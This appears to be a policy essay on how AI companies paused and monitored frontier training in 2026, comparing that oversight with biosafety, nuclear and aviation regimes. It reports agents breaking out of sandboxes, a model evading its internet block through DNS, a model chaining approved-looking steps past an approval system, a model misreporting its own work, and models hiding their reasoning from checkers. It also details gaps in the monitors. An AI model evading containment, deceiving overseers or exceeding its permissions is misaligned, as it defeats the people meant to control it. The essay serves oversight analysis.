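OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity during training, at every step of its output, and pass anything suspicious to AI systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as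 much computing as the work it covers.

The model then needs a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before customers can use it, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. Before most staff could use Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the company also required a test of whether the model behaved as intended.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, can review decisions about dangerous experiments and make recommendations. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In 2025 the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and its leaders served one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

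OpenAI's board works through its Safety and Security Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reported in 2024 that the committee's leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and that it could only make recommendations. Later that year, OpenAI made the committee independent and let it delay a release until a model met safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. The power to delay releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage.

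The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way. Before a model that reaches a "critical capability level" is released, Google's own governance bodies must accept a safety case for it. The same rule applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy has long left the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. All three companies leave approval to people who work for them.

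Regulators have limited power to enforce these rules. The framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases. Most of OpenAI's commitments about pausing a training run are therefore voluntary.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
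| Late July | OpenAI's research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Varied by job; some resumed quickly |
| From 7 August | OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Until each job met the rules |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
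| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| August | Outside cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models, and its riskier training environments | Breaches in Irregular's tests | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | An agent got past the internet block | 11 days |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and on staying within its task | Permanent for that version |

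In every case the company made the decision itself. OpenAI's August announcement does not name the person or committee responsible, though the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the decision to reporters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. The pause was narrow, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that other research, training and customer products continued.

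The pause on Astra began on 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI formally rated the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later, less than four weeks after the pause began. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to add protection, but the company can go ahead once it is satisfied with that protection.

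OpenAI stopped employees from using a new model built for long tasks. The model could find an approval system's blind spots and take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. Before bringing the model back, OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards to check whole sequences of actions.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the clearest case of researchers' concerns stopping a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, pushed ahead without permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

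The company gave up fairly little by cancelling, though, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers would have disliked a model that misreported its own work. Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be whether the company would cancel a model that customers badly want and only the safety staff distrust.

Anthropic described its own halt on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

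### How the September pause ended

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around its internet block while trying to identify the writer of a blog post. It sent questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot, quotes OpenAI's incident report at length. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member was examining it about three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff were unsure whether they should end the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

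A month earlier, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) had promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The confusion suggests the rules on stopping still weren't clear enough in practice.

The safety case for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second was only partly right. The monitors caught this agent but had rated some other requests too low because the replies were useless, even though a useless reply still showed that the agent had reached the internet. OpenAI also had a detector for unusual DNS traffic but had set it to ignore the environment where this run took place, so the block and the detector failed on the same route, as safeguards often do.

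OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had paused because teams of its own agents had tried to break out of the research systems, and some had escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a fresh run, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour. Giving up work it had paid for is some evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously.

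The evidence supporting the restart is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, and detection was not enough in September.

OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so nobody outside the company could question this evidence beforehand.

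Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks companies can handle such failures themselves. In an interview that Zinner quotes, he called the solution "as simple as engineering" and said companies should not ship products until they are in control. He also wants far more computing used to check models, which would help. But the July and September escapes happened during tests and training, when there was no product to hold back.

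### Safety cases and a faster stop

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September, during the pause. They cover reinforcement learning but not how staff or customers later use a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

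One specific recommendation is that developers store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would help with agents that fake entries. Another is that the systems that grade a model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If a grader punished a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and monitors would lose their best warning.

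By November OpenAI had made safety cases a condition of running agents in research and had built a system called Control Room to enforce this. Each job receives a number, and the computers that run the model check that the number is still valid before they produce any output. The model stops within 35 seconds if a researcher or a monitor cancels the job, and every job stops if Control Room breaks down.

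The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to stop. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and the teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a stop could take about an hour under the rules. In July the agents took nearly 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a stop within an hour would have prevented most of the spread if the agents had been monitored. Control Room addresses September's mechanical failure but cannot make a hesitant team decide faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no count of the jobs it has stopped.

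### Outside evaluators in the building

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. METR and Redwood Research then each placed one evaluator inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring system. The evaluators could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

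The terms of the pilot review favoured OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, and agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

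In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That would be much better than the pilot. Companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. This concern is reasonable, but it also gives companies a convenient reason to keep access narrow.

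Even an evaluator who sees everything an employee sees can't order a halt. Evaluators can warn the company and, if the contract allows, the public. A company that dislikes the warnings can decline to invite the evaluators back.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes the accord as a promise to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

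An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company stop or publish the finding. OpenAI had a board safety committee two years before it signed, so that part of the accord required little change. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up an industry standards body by early 2027. Common standards could make it easier for one company to pause without falling behind, but only if its rivals have to follow them too.

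### Warnings from staff

On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some models too dangerous to release. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources described tests in which the models were hard, and at times impossible, to control. Some models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Some staff believed the companies could still fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first and, according to Tom's Hardware, thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

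OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Neither company disputed the staff's account in its reply. Anthropic is right about internal models, which is an argument against any policy that focuses on release.

The worry is probably widespread, since so many sources at two rival companies share it, but anonymous accounts without test records can't show how often the models deceive anyone. The claim about hidden reasoning matters most for the controls described above. Control Room stops a job when a person or a monitor triggers it, and the monitors depend heavily on what the model writes as it works. If models learn to keep their plans out of that text, the company may never use its ability to stop a job quickly.

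### Is this more or less independent than a biosafety committee?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up entirely of staff, and the chief executive can reject its advice. A university's biosafety committee also consists largely of colleagues of the person who wants to do the experiment, but it has some outside members, and a project can lose its NIH funding if the committee withholds approval.

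The board's safety committee comes closer to a biosafety committee, since its members are directors rather than researchers and it can delay a release. But a biosafety committee reviews individual experiments before they begin, and a few directors could hardly do that for thousands of training and test jobs. The financial pressure also differs, because a university that refuses an experiment may lose a grant, while a developer that holds back its best model may lose customers, investors and its lead.

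Biosafety committees have limited independence because universities can exclude outsiders from the most sensitive reviews. Their main advantage is that an outside funder or regulator can punish a university that ignores them. AI developers could partly match this by agreeing to resume training after an escape only when outside evaluators have checked the repairs. METR and Redwood each sent one person to the pilot, so they would need many more staff to do these checks without making every pause much longer than 11 days.

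## How far does the comparison with biology laboratories hold?

AI companies borrowed their safety levels from biology, as reporters did the term "lab leak". David Manheim, who with Lewis counted 71 incidents involving dangerous pathogens, thinks people should rely on the comparison much less. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he argues that the differences between biological and AI risks matter more than the similarities.

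### Manheim's case and the replies

A pathogen has a fairly well-defined target, the host's body, which has evolved good defences. AI could do harm through computer systems, political institutions, supply chains or human bodies, most of which were not designed to resist it. Manheim adds that medicine has long experience of fighting epidemics, while plans for limiting harm from AI are mostly theoretical. He also found nothing in AI comparable to biology's clear standards for safe work, which biologists tend to accept because their own safety depends on them.

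Many of these differences reflect how far governments have got rather than the nature of the hazards. Manheim wrote that no body existed to receive reports of AI incidents, but California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office now receive them. If AI lacks standards that biology has, that is a reason to copy some of them. The breadth of the target is a more lasting difference, because no single measure can protect against the hazards of AI as a vaccine protects against a disease.

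His point about personal safety is harder to answer, because a virologist who skips a step may catch the virus, whereas nobody at OpenAI was in physical danger when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But laboratory staff also have less personal reason to be careful when a pathogen doesn't infect them. Foot-and-mouth virus almost never makes people ill, and nobody properly maintained the pipes at Pirbright, where laboratories worked with it.

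Commenters objected that pathogens attack crops and ecosystems too, and that immunologists can't tell whether a new vaccine will trigger an autoimmune reaction without tests and trials. Manheim replied that biologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to find out, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

In the best reply, a commenter called Steve argued that it is meaningless to ask whether two things are alike overall. His example was that he and Manheim have nearly the same anatomy but probably different taste in films, so whether one is a good guide to the other depends on the question. Manheim partly agreed. He accepts narrow comparisons, such as that countries may pursue both AI and biological weapons without appreciating the danger of losing control of them, but he strongly opposes the general claim that AI needs to be regulated as pathogens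 are.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that even a poor match can be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a successful policy would fail for AI. That is true, but it would justify almost any comparison. Comparing AI work with biology laboratories one feature at a time is more informative.

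### Is AI easier or harder to govern than a pathogen?

| Feature | Which is easier to govern | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the hazard is | Pathogen | A virus has fairly stable effects, while a model's effects depend on its tools and instructions |
| How it spreads | Pathogen, if weights leak; AI, if an agent escapes | A copied file needs no host, but a developer can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers |
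| Listing it in advance | Pathogen | Biologists know many of the dangerous natural ones, while developers learn what a model can do only by training and testing it |
| Testing containment | AI | Developers can repeat escape attempts in a harmless mock-up |
| Detecting exposure | AI, if an agent escapes; pathogen, if weights leak | Agents leave detailed records, but a copied file makes nobody ill |
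| Cure or patch | AI, for software flaws | Companies can often send out a patch within weeks, while some viruses still have no vaccine |
| How many places do the work | AI, for frontier models | A few companies train them, while hundreds of institutions handle dangerous pathogens |
| Who pays | Pathogen | Governments fund much of the work and can withdraw the money |

AI has most room to improve on biology in containment testing. A biology laboratory can check its filters and air pressure, but it can't release a virus 3,000 times to see how often it gets out. A developer could run 3,000 agents in a copy of its sandbox that is cut off from real systems. If none escaped, the developer could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an escape rate above 0.1 per cent per run. But a rate just below that would still mean nearly 30 escapes in 30,000 runs, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents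 in July. The result would also apply only to the model tested. Unlike a virus, an agent may search for gaps in its containment, and the next model will probably be better at finding them.

Records help only if someone reads and understands them. A reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes the escape of ROME, an agent that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training. A firewall caught it, but the team first took it for an ordinary security problem. They traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with their training records.

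There are few frontier AI developers, so inspectors could visit them all far more easily than the 276 organisations that were on the US select-agent register in one recent count. This advantage is short-lived for any given level of ability, because an equally capable open-weight model tends to appear within months. Biology laboratories are easier to regulate through funding, because the threat of losing federal money would frighten a university much more than a company that relies on investors and customers.

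Dangerous pathogens also exist whether or not anyone studies them. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, opposes making viruses more dangerous but thinks neglecting natural ones would be a dereliction of duty. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure people because they already knew it spreads between humans only with difficulty. Frontier AI models don't occur in nature, so a developer can't say it is preparing for a threat that would arise anyway, unless it means models its rivals will build.

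### The virologist's complaint

Rasmussen's satire of October 2026 makes a different objection, that the comparison is unfair to virologists. In it, a virus from Lab 1 infects a competing laboratory, and later viruses infect the government of Australia. Lab 2 boasts that it has secretly engineered viruses so dangerous that only a few other powerful laboratories may know about them. Labs 3 and 4 then eagerly announce their own leaks. The satire works because the public would never accept such conduct from virologists.

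The real difference between the two fields was nearly as large. According to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026), in a single week that summer the US health department formally banned dangerous gain-of-function research, while employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to help them slow down.

Rasmussen goes too far when she writes that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks." The ferret experiments had public funding, and Wain-Hobson points out that neither review boards nor the Biological Weapons Convention stopped such work. He also complains that researchers have resisted tighter rules throughout. Rasmussen is a little unfair to the AI companies too. Her satire shows them doing nothing to improve safety, but OpenAI had by then halted training for 11 days to repair its network. She is right about the main difference, though. An American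 virologist must register with the government before working with H5N1, while OpenAI could restart its hacking tests without asking anyone.

AI companies have begun to police biologists. After Anthropic reported its users' work on pathogens, one professor worried that such companies could decide what is dangerous and "just shut it down". In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson asks whether academics should decide instead, given how firmly they had backed Fouchier and Kawaoka. Both objections are sound, because neither a company with a product to protect nor a scientist's colleagues are neutral judges.

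### Which of biology's tools would work for AI?

Near-miss reporting should transfer well from biology labs to AI, because it depends on people's willingness to admit mistakes, not on the kind of hazard they handle. If OpenAI had shared a report in May 2026, when its staff noticed some of their agents' message-board activity, other developers could have learned what to look for.

Inspection has a good record in biology. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) studies the Federal Select Agent Program as a model for AI. From 2003 to 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme suspended or revoked the registrations of 10. From 2014 to 2021, it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty did need it, and the programme refused eight of those. The paper also reports interviews with three former officials of the agency that helps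 run the programme. They thought it worked, as former officials might be expected to, so the refusals are better evidence.

One of the same officials said that a researcher at her laboratory faced a year's wait for registration, by which time a frontier AI model would be out of date. Governments also struggle to hire AI experts. Inspection of AI developers would therefore need to be nearly continuous, with access to agents' records, rather than a visit every three years.

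Graded containment is useful in any field where most work is harmless and a small part is dangerous, because it reserves the expensive precautions for the dangerous part. Bloomfield and colleagues have already adapted it to biological data. Developers often can't tell in advance which grade a model needs. Biologists have the same problem with unfamiliar microbes, and they are advised to take stricter precautions until they know more. Developers could do the same by testing every new frontier model at the highest level and relaxing the rules only when the results justify it.

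Lists of dangerous agents would work poorly for AI. The select-agent list works for microbes that change little from year to year, but it misses engineered ones that nobody has made yet, and every new AI model presents the same problem. Canada's system would be a better guide because it lists the worst known pathogens but also requires a licence and a risk assessment for other potentially dangerous work, including work on new engineered organisms. An AI version could list dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and require a risk assessment for any other model above a certain size.

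Controls on physical materials don't work on a file, so many of the works that Hatz reviewed treat chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. Controlling chips is a reasonable way to limit who can train a frontier model, since training takes thousands of them. But it would do little to stop people from using a stolen model, because 14 chips may be enough to run it and companies everywhere own that many for ordinary purposes.

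### What nuclear power has that biosafety lacks

American nuclear plants need a licence regardless of who owns or funds them, and operators must show they are safe before they run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing a similar system for AI in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval.

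American policy is a long way from this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the June 2026 executive order on AI security explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A House bill introduced in November would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, before deployment. Even this requirement would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

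The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO collects data from every plant, lets operators compare their plants with the rest of the industry, and writes up the gaps it finds (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

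Utilities put up with this because one accident could ruin them all. AI developers don't yet have that incentive. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and its rivals suffered little from the episode. AI developers also compete much more directly than utilities that serve different regions, so they have more to lose by opening their records to one another. Even in the nuclear industry, the arrangement depends on which companies join. Only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers.

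AI governance could also borrow liability rules from other industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel, because an accident could cost more than the company responsible could pay. American reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if any plant has a serious accident, which gives each of them a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Biology laboratories and AI developers have no such fund. Critics of nuclear comparisons object that AI lacks the clear physical limits of nuclear technology. This is a serious problem for controlling who has AI, but much less of one for deciding who pays after an accident.

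### What aviation has that biosafety lacks

No independent body investigates accidents in American biology laboratories the way the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the aviation regulator, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and had failed to act on warnings in its own data. An investigator who worked for the regulator would have found it much harder to say so.

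However, the NTSB can only make recommendations. Eighteen months after the crash, the House and Senate had each passed a safety bill but could not agree on a single version.

Aviation also lets pilots report mistakes confidentially to an agency that cannot punish them. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote CircleID's article, once flew into controlled airspace because another radio call drowned out the instruction to stay clear. He reported it to NASA, which runs the reporting system, and received limited immunity. Other pilots can read the lessons in public bulletins. By contrast, an American biology laboratory that loses a select agent must report it to the programme that can suspend its work. That is necessary for serious releases, but it discourages people from mentioning small ones.

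Technology companies proposed an AI version, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE's draft rules require a report even if the developer believed the test was a simulation, which would cover the breaches in Irregular's tests. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, Hugging Face and Nvidia among the drafters, but none of the four developers whose agents broke into other organisations.

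Accascina's main criticism is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since governments could only observe. A reader raised the more basic problem that outsiders often can't see an AI incident, whereas air traffic controllers can see a plane go astray without waiting for the pilot to report it. The reader also doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after such a summer. Lawmakers could instead protect the engineer who files the report, as the aviation system protects the pilot.

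Two bills would create an investigator for AI. A House bill, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, would put a board with no enforcement power inside CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Senator Edward Markey's bill, described in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, would create an independent board that could subpoena evidence, publish its findings and collect anonymous reports of near misses. Markey's board is closer to the NTSB and looks like the better design, because its subpoena power means it would not have to accept the limits that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. But it would concentrate on government systems and critical infrastructure, so it might not have taken the Hugging Face case.
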